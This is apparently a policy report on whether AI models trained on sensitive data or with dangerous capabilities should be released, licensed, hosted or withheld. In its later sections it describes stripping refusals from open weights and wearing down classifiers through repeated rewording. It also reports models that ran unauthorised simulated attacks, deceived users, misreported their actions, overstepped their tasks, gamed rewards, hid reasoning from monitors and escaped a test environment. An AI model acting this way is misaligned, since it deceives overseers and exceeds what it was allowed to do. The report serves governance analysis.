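In a later notice, NIH described the ban as a temporary pause and asked for advice on protecting genomic data when researchers build generative tools. The consultation closed on 16 July 2025 (NIH, *Comment Form*, 2025). The ban lasts until NIH issues further guidance. In December 2025, NIH (2025) proposed broader rules on access to human data, but none of the proposed requirements were specific to generative models.

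The December proposal does consider imputation servers, which are similar to hosted models. An imputation server fills in gaps in a person's genetic data by comparing it with a reference panel built from many other people's genomes. Users upload their data and get back the completed version. Although they never receive the panel, NIH has allowed such servers only in limited cases, such as one that encrypts its results and deletes the data after seven days. NIH is now considering whether to let approved researchers build their own, if they protect the panel against known attacks and if NIH or another federal agency funds or runs the server.

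### What a licence can add

NIH's agreement settles who may hold a model, for which project and until when. Data protection law leaves much of this to the parties, and has nothing to say about it if the model is anonymous. Suppose the Scottish TRE decides to license its sepsis model to the hospital in Leeds. The licence might include these terms:

- *Purpose.* The hospital may use the model to predict sepsis in its own patients, and for nothing else.
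- *Re-identification.* Staff may not try to learn anything about the people in the training data. If they do so by accident, they must tell the TRE and nobody else.
- *Sharing.* The hospital may not pass on the model, and that includes giving it to a software supplier the licence doesn't name.
- *New versions.* A fine-tuned or compressed copy is subject to the same terms as the original.
- *Audit.* The TRE may inspect where the file is and who has opened it.
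- *Expiry.* After three years, the hospital must renew the licence or delete every copy, including backups, and confirm in writing that it has done so.

The ban on re-identification needs an exception for agreed security tests. Otherwise, it would stop honest researchers from attacking the model to find out whether it leaks, without deterring dishonest ones. The term on new versions is easy to forget, but without it a hospital could argue that a model it had briefly fine-tuned was no longer the one it had licensed.

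If a model's licence has an expiry date, the TRE can repeat its tests with the latest methods and refuse to renew the licence if the model fails. Most hospitals would probably then delete their copies, leaving fewer places from which the model could be stolen.

DARE UK recommends extra clauses in the end-user licence and in the declaration that researchers sign before they start. If the model depends on query limits after it leaves the TRE, a contract should also state who must maintain them.

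Data use registers are public lists of the projects that have used an organisation's data, and DARE UK also wants them to cover trained models. An entry for the sepsis model could name the hospitals that hold it, the records it was trained on, the controls on it and the date its licence ends. Patients could then find out that a model trained on their records was in use in Leeds, and a journalist who was offered a copy elsewhere would know whom to contact. A secret copy wouldn't appear in the register, though, and the register's accuracy depends on the organisation that updates it.

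### Three ways to license a model

Licences differ in how much the owner learns about a user before handing over the file. An open licence with use restrictions lets anybody download the model but forbids certain uses. BLOOM, a language model that an international group of researchers released in 2022, has such a licence. It forbids using the model to give medical advice, for example, and requires anyone who passes the model on to pass on the restrictions too.

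A click-through gate makes users accept the terms, and usually give a name and email address, before they can download. Meta uses one for many of its later Llama models. Credentialed access goes further. PhysioNet, an online library of medical research data run from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, uses it for sensitive datasets such as MIMIC-IV, and for some models trained on hospital notes. Users have to prove who they are, complete a course on research with human subjects and sign an agreement for the dataset or model they want. They promise not to identify anyone or share their access, and to report any identifying details they find. These duties continue after the agreement ends.

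| | Open licence with restrictions | Click-through gate | Credentialed access |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the owner knows about the user | Usually nothing | Whatever the user typed | Identity, employer and training |
| Can the owner refuse someone? | No | Sometimes | Yes |
| What the owner can do about a known breach | Sue, if it can find the user | Sue, if the details are real | Sue, end access to other data and tell the employer |
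| What physically stops the user from copying the file | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

A click-through gate protects a TRE little more than an open licence does, because someone planning to attack a model can give a false name. Similarly, under NIH's proposed policy for data, a repository that only makes users register, or gives them non-binding guidance, would not count as controlled access. A repository outside NIH's own system would have to review each request in advance, check the requester's identity, restrict sharing with certain countries and meet a security standard.

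The legal test applies to all three arrangements. If a model is personal data, it cannot be released under an open licence, and even credentialed users need a legal ground for holding it.

### The LLaMA leak

The best-known failure of a restricted release involved LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights that Meta announced on 24 February 2023. Meta was not trying to protect patients, but it gave the weights only to researchers it approved case by case, under a licence for non-commercial research. About a week later, somebody posted a link to the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board. People copied the files from one another through a file-sharing network, which had no central server that Meta could close. Meta sent takedown requests to websites, but copies remained easy to find.

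The full set of files was more than 200 gigabytes and still spread within days. A random forest that predicts sepsis might be small enough to send by email.

The person who broke Meta's terms had agreed to them, but most of those who later downloaded the files had not. A contract generally binds only the people who make it. An owner might try to use copyright or confidentiality law against these downloaders, but would have to find them first, and it is uncertain whether copyright protects weights.

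An organisation that obtains a leaked model containing personal data has to comply with data protection law even if it hasn't signed an agreement. In the UK, it is also a crime to knowingly re-identify someone from de-identified personal data without the consent of the organisation responsible for the data, although there are some defences. These laws give the people in the training data some protection after a leak, but in practice they do little against an anonymous person in another country.

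#### Finding out who broke the terms

Owners also struggle to detect breaches by people who did sign. An auditor can check where the hospital keeps the model and who has opened it, but not whether an employee took a copy home and tested it on a neighbour's details. Official oversight can be incomplete even for raw data. In a report cited in NIH's proposal, the Government Accountability Office, which audits US federal agencies, recommended that NIH start to monitor proactively and comprehensively whether researchers follow its rules for human genomic data.

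The owner could at least make leaks easier to trace by changing the last digits of some weights differently in each recipient's copy and keeping a record of the changes. This would barely affect the predictions. If a copy appeared online, the owner could check it against the record to identify the recipient it came from. But a careful thief could erase the mark by rounding all the weights, and two recipients could locate the marks by comparing their copies.

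### Do identified users behave better?

People who favour credentialed access can reply that LLaMA is a poor comparison. Whoever leaked it could expect admiration because many people wanted a free and powerful language model, but few want a model that predicts sepsis in Scottish patients. An anonymous downloader also has almost nothing to lose, while a hospital that misused such a model could lose access to other data, research funding and its patients' trust, and the regulator could fine it.

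This seems right about deliberate attacks by institutions, but there is little evidence, and some of it suggests otherwise. UK Biobank had approved its researchers and bound them to its terms, yet it believes that the data offered for sale in 2026 left through their accounts. Because it knew who the researchers were, it could at least ask them to confirm that they had deleted their older downloads, which would not have been possible after an open release.

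The number of recipients matters as much as their reliability. If each of n recipients independently has a probability p of leaking the model, the chance of at least one leak is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each recipient has a 1% risk of leaking the model, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% for ten recipients, 63% for 100 and almost 100% for 1,000. Better vetting lowers the risk per recipient, but a popular model may have enough recipients to cancel out the benefit. If vetting cut the risk to 0.1%, 1,000 recipients would still give a 63% chance of a leak, and one leak is enough to make the model available to everyone.

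A signed agreement is therefore most useful when a few known hospitals need a model that has nearly passed the release checks. If hundreds of organisations want the model, the TRE should assume that a copy will eventually become public and release it only if it would be safe for anyone to have.

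## What if the danger lies in what the model can do?

A model that can find unknown flaws in hospital software and write programs that exploit them is dangerous to release even if it reveals nothing about anyone. Its developer has to find out what the model can do, how well its safeguards work and how much it would help attackers beyond what they already have. Developers usually let a few organisations use such a model first, or offer a version that refuses certain requests, and rarely withhold it from everybody.

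### Why privacy tests do not help

Privacy tests check for the influence of a few people's records, but a dangerous ability seldom depends on so few records. A model that learned how to attack computer networks by training on vast amounts of code could pass all of these tests and still write a working attack.

Testers have to look for a dangerous ability by giving the model tasks, because nobody can find one by reading the weights. This makes the ability easy to underestimate. A model may fail when it has to answer at once but succeed when it has a search engine, a place to run code and several hours.

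### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which a developer commits to stronger safeguards or restricted access. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous abilities, has two such levels for cyberattacks. Roughly, a model is "High" if it can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems with no human help. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development because it could do damage while only the company's staff are using it.

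METR (2025), a research organisation that tests AI models, sets out how to use such levels in an example framework for AI companies. The company compares a model's test results with the risk tiers it has defined, judges whether its safeguards are strong enough for the matching tier, and only then decides whether to develop, release or use the model. As with a TRE's disclosure limits, it helps to set the levels before there is a model that people are eager to launch.

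Tests don't always give a clear answer. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to its model Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for help with chemical and biological weapons, though it had not shown that the model had done so. This approach is cautious, and it means that a model may be restricted without having been proven dangerous.

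DeepSeek, a Chinese company known for letting anyone download its models, published its own conditions on 3 December 2026. According to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026), the policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation of people and loss of human control. For each area, DeepSeek will place a model in one of three tiers, with stricter requirements the closer the model comes to the most advanced systems available. A model with mediocre overall scores can therefore face the strictest requirements in one area.

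DeepSeek may withhold the weights of a model at or beyond the frontier in some area unless its analysis finds a safety margin, which it will document internally. The Bulgarian outlet Actualno quotes the company as saying that its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement (*И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, 2026). This is probably true of every developer's thresholds. DeepSeek has not withheld any model's weights under the policy.

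### How much does the model help an attacker?

A model that can explain how a virus spreads may add nothing to a textbook. Testers therefore try to measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than without it. A typical trial works like this:

1. The testers recruit people with about the same skill as the attackers they are worried about.
2. They assign them at random to two groups. One group may use the internet, and the other may also use the model with its refusals switched off.
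3. Both groups attempt a safe substitute for the real task, such as growing a harmless microbe or breaking into a copy of a company's network.
4. The testers compare the groups' results.

Suppose 10 of 100 people succeed without the model and 30 of 100 succeed with it. The model has tripled the success rate, and chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. With 20 people in each group, the same rates would mean two successes without the model and six with it, which could easily be luck. Large trials with skilled people are slow and expensive, so developers often have to decide from small ones.

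Anthropic ran a trial of this kind on Claude Opus 4. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had the model scored 63%. But carrying out a plan also takes laboratory skills, which a written test can't measure.

### Can the safeguards be removed?

A company that hosts a model can train it to refuse harmful requests, run a separate program (a classifier) that blocks dangerous questions and answers, and close the accounts of people who keep trying, but each of these safeguards is imperfect. Suppose an attacker keeps rewording a dangerous request, and each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting through. Over 200 attempts, the chance that at least one works is 87%. If the company closes the account after ten blocked attempts, the chance falls to about 10%, although the attacker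 can open another account. Testers should therefore measure how much time and how many accounts an attack takes, as well as how often a single request gets through.

Stricter classifiers also block more legitimate work, because an engineer who asks how to exploit a flaw so they can test a fix sends much the same request as a criminal.

Somebody who downloads the weights can run the model without the classifier or the account checks. The only safeguard that comes with the weights is the model's tendency to refuse, and further training can remove it. In 2024 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI abilities, removed the refusals from two versions of Meta's Llama 3. The version with 8 billion weights took one minute on a single graphics processor, and the version with 70 billion took half an hour.

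A developer considering an open release should therefore assume that users will get the model without its safeguards. DeepSeek plans to switch off its service's protections when it tests models intended for download, and it won't treat approval for its website or API as approval to publish the weights. In a stricter test, the developer would also retrain the model to be harmful, as an attacker could, before measuring what it can do.

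### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk that releasing a model adds to what exists already. If N₀ people a year would attempt an attack without the model and a proportion p₀ of them would succeed, and the release changes these figures to N₁ and p₁, the number of extra successful attacks is:

N₁ × p₁ − N₀ × p₀

Suppose 1,000 people attempt a certain kind of attack each year, and 2% succeed with existing tools. If a new model raises the success rate to 5%, it adds 30 successful attacks. If a model that anyone can download has already raised the rate to 4.5%, the new one adds only five. But people who previously lacked the skill may also start trying once they can use the new model. If 500 more people try and the rate rises from 2% to 5%, the model adds 55 successful attacks.

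Some rules reflect this thinking. In an August version of its example framework, METR (2025) waives certain protections for unreleased weights, such as encryption and measures against dishonest staff, if the model is less capable than an open-weight model already on the market. This is sensible because a thief would gain little by stealing a model less capable than one they could download for free.

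The weakness of marginal risk is that the baseline moves. Six releases that each raise the success rate by half a percentage point may each look acceptable, but together they raise it from 2% to 5%. DeepSeek's tiers may have the same problem, since they depend on how close a model is to the frontier. A model that DeepSeek would withhold today could look ordinary in a year without being any less dangerous. Developers could guard against this by also comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available on a stated date.

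They should also count benefits. The formula leaves out the attacks that a model prevents by helping defenders find and repair flaws, and those could outnumber the attacks it makes possible.

### Structured access

In structured access, a developer keeps the model instead of handing out copies, and decides who may use it, for what and under which conditions. Toby Shevlane, a governance researcher, set out the idea in 2022. Structured access uses the same methods as a TRE's query service, but the developer mainly watches for harmful use of the answers, not for attempts to learn about the training data.

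The developer can give different users different versions of the model. A student might get one that refuses to write attack code, while a team that maintains a widely used operating system gets one that will write it. The developer can also start with a few users and admit more after watching what they do, and it can withdraw a function that turns out to be dangerous. A patient user might still train a weaker copy of the model on its answers.

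*Staged release* is an older, related approach. The developer publishes weaker or smaller versions first and sees how people use them before publishing stronger ones. If the versions are released as downloads, the developer can stop publishing new ones at any point but can't take back copies people already have.

### Five restricted models

| Model | Ground for the restriction | Who had access | What ended it |
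|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | Possible use for fake news, impersonation and spam | Everyone, to small versions; research partners, to larger ones | Full release after nine months |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Skill at finding and exploiting software flaws | Partners that maintain important software | Mythos-class models with safeguards, in June |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Critical cyber ability | A small group, to the strongest cyber functions; customers, to the rest | OpenAI planned to widen access |
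| GPT-6.1 Astra (planned for October 2026) | Misleading reports and acting without permission | No public access | OpenAI shelved it to look for the cause |
| Gemini 4 Argon (September 2026) | Safety concerns while testing continued | Governments, trusted partners and a few testers | Wider release after two weeks |

#### GPT-2

GPT-2 had 1.5 billion weights and could continue a piece of text for several paragraphs. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but published only a version with 124 million weights. It published larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. Before the full release, it gave larger versions to university researchers, who studied how convincing the model's text was and whether software could detect it.

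OpenAI ended the restriction after finding no strong evidence of misuse. By then others had built similar models, and two graduate students had published their own version of the full model in August. The caution looks excessive now that far more capable models are free to download. But OpenAI's evidence was fairly weak, because someone who generates spam on their own computer has no reason to report it.

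#### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic decided in April 2026 not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. According to its system card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its tests, the model's skills could be used both to fix software flaws and to exploit them. Global News' *Anthropic says new Claude Mythos AI is too risky for public use* (2026) quotes the card as limiting access to "organizations that maintain important software infrastructure", which may use the model only for cybersecurity work.

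Such an arrangement is meant to give defenders a head start. Suppose the model can find 100 serious flaws in a common program. If the program's maintainers repair 80 of them before attackers get a similar model, attackers can use only the other 20, plus any of the 80 on computers whose owners haven't installed the repairs. Hospitals would benefit less because they are often slow to update their equipment.

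In June Anthropic released Mythos-class models, relying on safeguards instead of limiting access to a short list of users. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said that the whole delay ran from February to June and that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" because of it.

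#### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI restricted particular functions of GPT-6 Astra and sold the rest. In September 2026, the company said the model had reached OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* explains that, with suitable tools and access, the model could find new flaws and work out how to attack secure systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI limited the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. The company said in its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), that it would widen access through a programme called Daybreak.

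Some independent evidence suggests the concern was justified. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested whether the model, in a simulation, would carry out an attack through a software supplier without being asked or authorised to. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that it did so in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute had switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, so the figures describe the model itself, not the service that customers use.

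#### GPT-6.1 Astra

The problem with GPT-6.1 Astra was how it might behave when working for an honest user. OpenAI shelved the planned October release after internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes described its actions inaccurately. It also went beyond its authorized task without checking with the user, and Mint adds that it relied on outside tools when that was unsafe.

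Vetting the users would not solve this. A well-meaning hospital could ask the model to tidy up a database, and the model could falsely report that it had changed nothing else. The ability itself is also useful, since the same model was less likely to give up on difficult tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between persistence and staying within limits. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, OpenAI plans to investigate the cause and keep refining the underlying model.

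#### Gemini 4 Argon

Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 and withheld it from the public "for now". The first users belonged to Google's Fairwind Program, which Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app* describes as a group of governments and trusted partners that need its most advanced cybersecurity abilities. A small group of testers also had access while Google continued its own tests.

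Google opened Gemini 4 Argon to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 13 October, according to its announcement, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026). Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* reports that free users of Gemini still couldn't use it. That limit looks commercial, because it wouldn't stop a criminal from buying a month's subscription for $20.

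Google kept a separate arrangement for cybersecurity, in which vetted defenders get a version of Argon with specialised cyber abilities. The News International's *Google’s flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon is here* reports that the company will admit hundreds more of them to Fairwind. The two-week restriction may have been long enough to finish the tests, but it left defenders little time to repair anything.

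### Models that design DNA and proteins

Biological design models learn from DNA or protein sequences and generate new ones. In 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University used models from the Evo family to design whole genomes for a virus that infects bacteria. Sixteen of about 300 designs produced working viruses. Such viruses don't infect people and may help treat antibiotic-resistant infections, but a model that could do the same for a human virus would be very dangerous.

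Evo 2's developers wanted to publish its weights, so they trained it without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. The model performed poorly on tasks involving those viruses. People who download the weights can't undo this gap in what the model learned as easily as they could switch off a refusal.

But someone can fill the gap by training the model further. Black and colleagues tested this in 2025 by training Evo 2 on the genomes of 110 viruses that harm people. After this training, the model made better predictions about human viruses that were not in the added data. It could also identify variants of the COVID-19 virus that evade immunity, but only with an AUC of about 0.6, not far above guessing. The experiment recovered part of the missing ability, but it did not produce a virus or show that the model could design one.

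Leaving data out seems to work better for language models. O'Brien and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on text after filtering out material relevant to biological weapons. The models withstood further training on 300 million tokens of such material, far more than safeguards added after training usually withstand. But they could still use dangerous information in the prompt, so filtering helps less when a model can search the internet.

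Viral genomes are easy to find in public databases, which may be why Black and colleagues could undo the filtering. Some biosecurity researchers therefore want to restrict the most dangerous data too, for instance by keeping it in environments much like a TRE. This would delay some vaccine research, and it wouldn't restrict copies that people have already downloaded.

The alternative is structured access, which biologists tend to call managed access. Users usually have to show who they are and where they work. EvolutionaryScale combined both methods in 2024 for its protein model ESM3. It published a small version after removing data on viruses and toxins, and offered the largest version only through a hosted service.

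Managed access suits biology fairly well, because a specialised model has far fewer users than a chatbot, and most of those users work for institutions that can vouch for them. But many of these models come from university groups that don't have the money to run a service for years. Researchers in countries with few recognised institutions could also find it hard to qualify for access. A person with a dangerous design still has to make it, so companies that sell custom DNA can add another check by screening orders.

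### Doubts inside the companies

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported on 24 November that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their most powerful internal models can ever be safely released, a view that goes well beyond any of these restrictions. Her sources, more than two dozen unnamed people familiar with the debates, told her that the models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests.

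The sources give two main reasons for concern. Developers train these models partly by trial and error, rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models get better at earning the reward by cheating. Developers also rely on reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, but the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it. Some sources say researchers can fix these problems, while others call for developers to stop training new models.

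Outsiders cannot check this testimony, and it comes from only two dozen people at companies that employ thousands. It is stronger evidence that there is a serious internal debate than of how many employees hold each view. The replies that Mills quotes do not dispute her account. OpenAI told her that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might hold models back even if doing so hurt the company. The problems she describes also resemble those OpenAI had acknowledged in GPT-6.1 Astra.

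Withholding a model from the public does not ensure that it is contained. In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Six days after Mills's report, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that the company delayed early training of its next model from November to January. Amodei called the training delay a precaution, not a response to any incident. The pause does not confirm what the unnamed employees believe. According to Tech Trenches, it applies to some newer models until Anthropic's misuse classifiers improve, and the company had released the updated models Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

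A company could also let outsiders benefit from a model without giving them general access to it. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* describes a proposal to offer limited access through products for business, science and mathematics. A mathematician could submit a problem and receive a proof, but could not ask the same model to break into a network. The company would still have to run the full model internally.

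### Self-interest and secrecy

Calling a model too dangerous to release is also good publicity. Daniel Escott, the head of Formic AI, told Global News that people should take Anthropic's document on Mythos "with a grain of salt". Tech Trenches makes a more detailed case about the November delay, noting that only Anthropic's own documents give the original and new dates for training, and only Anthropic decides when its safeguards are good enough. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company's shares rose on the news.

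The rise in the share price is weak evidence of a motive. Tech Trenches puts it at about 7%, but notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day whatever the company announced. It also accepts that there was some kind of delay, because Anthropic had described one in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. A restriction can also be both profitable and justified. Moshe Lander, an economist who spoke to Global News, compared holding back Mythos to the way a drug company keeps testing a medicine before selling it.

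Drug companies, however, have to convince a regulator. Branka Marijan of Project Ploughshares, a Canadian peace research institute, objected that AI companies decide for themselves what counts as a concern, with no public process. Outside testing would answer much of this criticism, as it did in part for GPT-6 Astra. Amodei (2026) calls for laws on risk assessment, testing and auditing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Mathur explains in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei's proposal would let regulators block both commercial releases and internal use. Other critics want companies to do much more. The blogger thezvi considers even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate" in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

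### Defenders who are left out

A short list of partners protects some people better than others. A large software company on the list can search its products for flaws with the best available model, while a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains a free program does not have access to it. Escott guessed that some partners would want to keep the model from others.

The developer can't admit everyone who claims to be a defender, because an attacker could lie to get an account, and each new account is another that could be stolen. Starting with the people who maintain the most widely used software, as Anthropic said it did, makes sense because one repair protects everyone who installs it. But that doesn't help a hospital with software that no one else uses. The developer could offer to scan that software itself and send the hospital a list of flaws, without giving anyone there an account.

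### Rivals with similar models

Escott also argued that if Anthropic refused to sell such a model, somebody else would build and sell one. This is probably right in the long run, but the delay can still be worthwhile. Mathur reports Amodei's estimate that the leading American companies are often a few months apart, and that Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones. If a model would add 30 successful attacks a year and a rival releases an equivalent after eight months, withholding it prevents about 20 attacks. It prevents more if defenders use the eight months to fix the flaws that the rival's model would find.

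Rivals may also limit their models' dangerous abilities. Actualno reports that Alibaba and Tencent, two of China's largest technology companies, have released advanced models with reduced ability to carry out cyberattacks. But it cites an October 2026 analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found published safety test results for only 3.6% of 857 models from nine leading Chinese developers. Outsiders can't tell whether the developers tested the other models for dangerous abilities. A company that withholds a model therefore can't be sure how long its restriction will matter, and it should plan on the shorter estimate when deciding which defenders to help first.

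## Should any model be withheld for good?

A TRE should rarely withhold a model for good. It will often have good reason to refuse to release a particular file, but that reason usually disappears once researchers retrain the model, add a safeguard or get a permission they lacked. A permanent ban on releasing trained models would protect the people in the data better than case-by-case decisions do, but it would also keep useful models from patients. Nobody knows enough to say confidently which effect is larger.

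### Three meanings of "never"

Someone who says that a model must never leave may mean one of three things:

- *Never in this form.* This file has to stay, as with a support vector machine that stores patients' records, but another version could leave.
- *Never without a named safeguard.* The model can leave only once the researchers have added a particular protection, such as strict differentially private training.
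- *Never at all.* No version may leave, whatever the researchers do to it.

Researchers need to know which of these a refusal means so they can tell whether it is worth trying again. UK LLC's ban on releasing models sounds like the third. But the ban is under review, so in practice it is closer to the second, except that UK LLC doesn't name a safeguard for researchers to work towards.

### The case for a permanent bar

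A TRE can later release a model it wrongly withheld, but it cannot undo a wrongful release, and attacks are likely to improve while copies are in circulation. The risk also builds up across models. If a TRE releases one model a month for ten years, and each has an independent 1% chance of eventually exposing someone, the chance that at least one of the 120 models does so is about 70%. Checkers who consider each model separately might reasonably approve them all without anyone having agreed to a 70% risk.

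The people in the data did not choose this risk. Volunteers in a drug trial hear about the dangers before they agree to take part, but nobody asks most patients before training a model on their routine records. The risk is also uneven. Hotchkiss and colleagues estimate how likely an attacker who knows only a man's year of birth, marital status and postcode district would be to identify him in a de-identified dataset. For a man born in 1962, the likelihood was 3% if he had never married and 87% if he was in a same-sex partnership. These figures are for records, not trained models, but models also tend to expose unusual people most.

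A leak could also damage research that had nothing to do with the model. Ritchie and colleagues say data holders know that a disclosure people wrongly believe happened can do as much damage as a real one. There is some evidence that distrust spreads between organisations. Tonkin (2026), in *BMA urges GPs to withhold patient data*, reports that the British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' union, urged general practitioners (GPs) in England to stop sharing patient data outside their practices as part of a month of collective action. The dispute was about the GPs' contract, but the BMA expected patient groups to welcome the action, partly because of reported data breaches at organisations such as UK Biobank. A failure at one organisation had become an argument for giving less data to others, although this doesn't show that any research project lost data as a result.

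### What patients and data owners think

Hotchkiss and colleagues held a workshop for members of the public, with talks about AI and TREs followed by discussion. Afterwards, 82% were happy for researchers to train AI models on their data inside a TRE, and only 12% were happy for them to do so outside one. The workshop's report lists the share who objected to both as 0.06%, presumably a misprint for 6%.

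This is weak evidence for a permanent bar. The percentages are consistent with only 17 answers, split 14, two and one, and those for some other questions are consistent with about ten. The organisers' talks may also have influenced the participants, as the share who thought AI was good for healthcare rose from 18% at the start to 56% at the end. And the question was about where researchers should train a model, not whether a finished model could leave. In discussion, participants wanted the public to help decide which models researchers develop and share. This suggests they did not rule out sharing.

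Data owners, at a separate workshop, did not ask for a ban either. They felt they lacked the expertise to assess AI projects and relied on the TRE to guide them. But they thought simulated attacks would give them enough assurance to approve a release. Most researchers were unaware of the risks their own models posed. Hotchkiss and colleagues concluded that TREs should minimise the need for release without hindering research, but should still allow a release when researchers need one and the model passes rigorous tests.

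### What a permanent bar would cost

Withholding a model for good makes research harder to check. NHS England's *Advisory Group for Data (AGD)* (2025) contains the minutes of a panel that advises the health service on access to data. Several projects planned to build models, and the panel warned that the training data would not be readily available after the research programme ended, which would be a problem if anyone needed to replicate the work. If other researchers can get neither the data nor the model, they have to take the published results on trust.

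Patients can also lose out when a model is withheld for good. The Foresight model was trained on records from across England. King's College London, which helped develop it, says that covering the whole population lets it make predictions for all demographic groups and for rare conditions. A single hospital would have too few patients with a rare condition to train such a model. If a model like this can't leave the secure environment and nobody pays to host it, the patients whose records went into it may get nothing in return.

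Fewer people can look for a model's faults if it never leaves the secure environment. Suppose a hosted model underestimates the risk of heart attacks in women under 50. Each hospital sees few such cases and may not notice a pattern, while an outside researcher with a copy could test thousands of invented patients in an afternoon. The host can admit outside testers or let them run code where the model is, but it chooses the testers and may prefer people who are unlikely to embarrass it.

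The host also gains power over everyone who relies on the model. It can raise the price, turn away a rival research group, or close the service. A TRE could limit this power by letting an independent panel decide who gets access, publishing the reasons for refusals, and placing a spare copy in a second secure environment in case the first closes.

### Comparing release with hosting

A rough calculation shows what the choice depends on. Suppose that releasing a model would yield a benefit of 100 over ten years, in whatever units, and hosting it would yield 80, because some clinics could not use the service. Release also adds a 5% chance of serious harm of size H. On average, release is then worth 100 − 0.05H, so it is worse than hosting if H is greater than 400. More generally, the harm at which the two are equal is:

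H = (benefit of release − benefit of hosting) / added chance of harm

Modest changes to the assumptions make a large difference.

| Assumption changed | Release is worse if the harm exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 400 |
| Release adds a 1% chance of harm | 2,000 |
| Release adds a 20% chance of harm | 100 |
| Hosting yields 95 | 100 |
| Hosting yields 40 | 1,200 |
| Hosting has a 30% chance of ending after three years | About 740 |

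In the last row, hosting yields only 24 if it ends early, so its average benefit falls from 80 to about 63. A TRE that can't count on long-term funding for its server therefore has a weaker case for refusing release.

The benefits are the easiest of these numbers to estimate, since a trial can measure how much a model helps patients and a survey can estimate how many clinics would use a hosted version. The chance of harm is much harder to estimate, because a TRE would rarely hear about attacks on a released copy. The size of the harm depends heavily on public trust. Suppose the TRE supports 200 other projects, each worth 100. A scandal that reduced their value by only 2% would do 400 worth of harm, even if the leak hurt few people. It is hard to say whether 2% is too high or too low, so someone who already favoured release or hosting could easily choose plausible figures to support it.

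### What precaution adds

One way to deal with this uncertainty is to choose the option with the least bad worst case. If hosting adds no risk of its own, this rule favours hosting whenever the harm from release could exceed 20, however unlikely that harm is. The rule is too strict to be much use. A hosted model can also leak, so the same reasoning could forbid hosting, or even training. The rule also ignores patients who are harmed because their hospital doesn't have the model.

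A better reason for precaution is that a TRE can release a hosted model later but can't take back a released one. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a damaging attack is possible, and the harm would be 300. Releasing the model now is worth 85 on average, slightly more than hosting it for the full ten years. But the TRE could instead host the model for two years while researchers attack it, and release it only if they find nothing. Suppose that if a damaging attack is possible, this testing would reveal it four times out of five.

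- There is a 4% chance that the researchers find an attack. The TRE then keeps hosting the model, for a total benefit of 80.
- There is a 96% chance that they find nothing. Two years of hosting and eight of release then yield 16 + 80 = 96.
- In 1% of all cases, the researchers miss a damaging attack and the release causes harm of 300, an average cost of 3.

The plan is worth 0.04 × 80 + 0.96 × 96 − 3, or about 92, more than either immediate release or permanent hosting. Delay has a downside, so the plan works only if the TRE learns something in the meantime. If testing had less than about a 28% chance of revealing a damaging attack, the TRE would do better to release the model at once.

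The calculation also adds up gains and losses that affect different people. The benefits may go to future patients, while the harm falls on a few people in the data who never agreed to take a risk. A data owner could reasonably give double weight to harm to those people, which would lower the original limit from 400 to 200. How much extra weight they deserve is a moral question that better estimates would not answer.

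### Which models should never leave at all?

The clearest case for withholding a model permanently is one whose purpose is to reveal information about the people in its training data, such as an assistant that recalls any patient's history when given their name. Any safeguard that made it safe to release would also make it useless. Even for this kind of model, the decision depends on what the people in the data want. A woman who is losing her speech might train a model to imitate her voice, and she would have good reason to want a copy on her own computer.

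If a model's only function is to design viruses that infect people, a harmless version would not do the same job. But most models with a dangerous ability have other uses, and the developer may be able to offer those separately.

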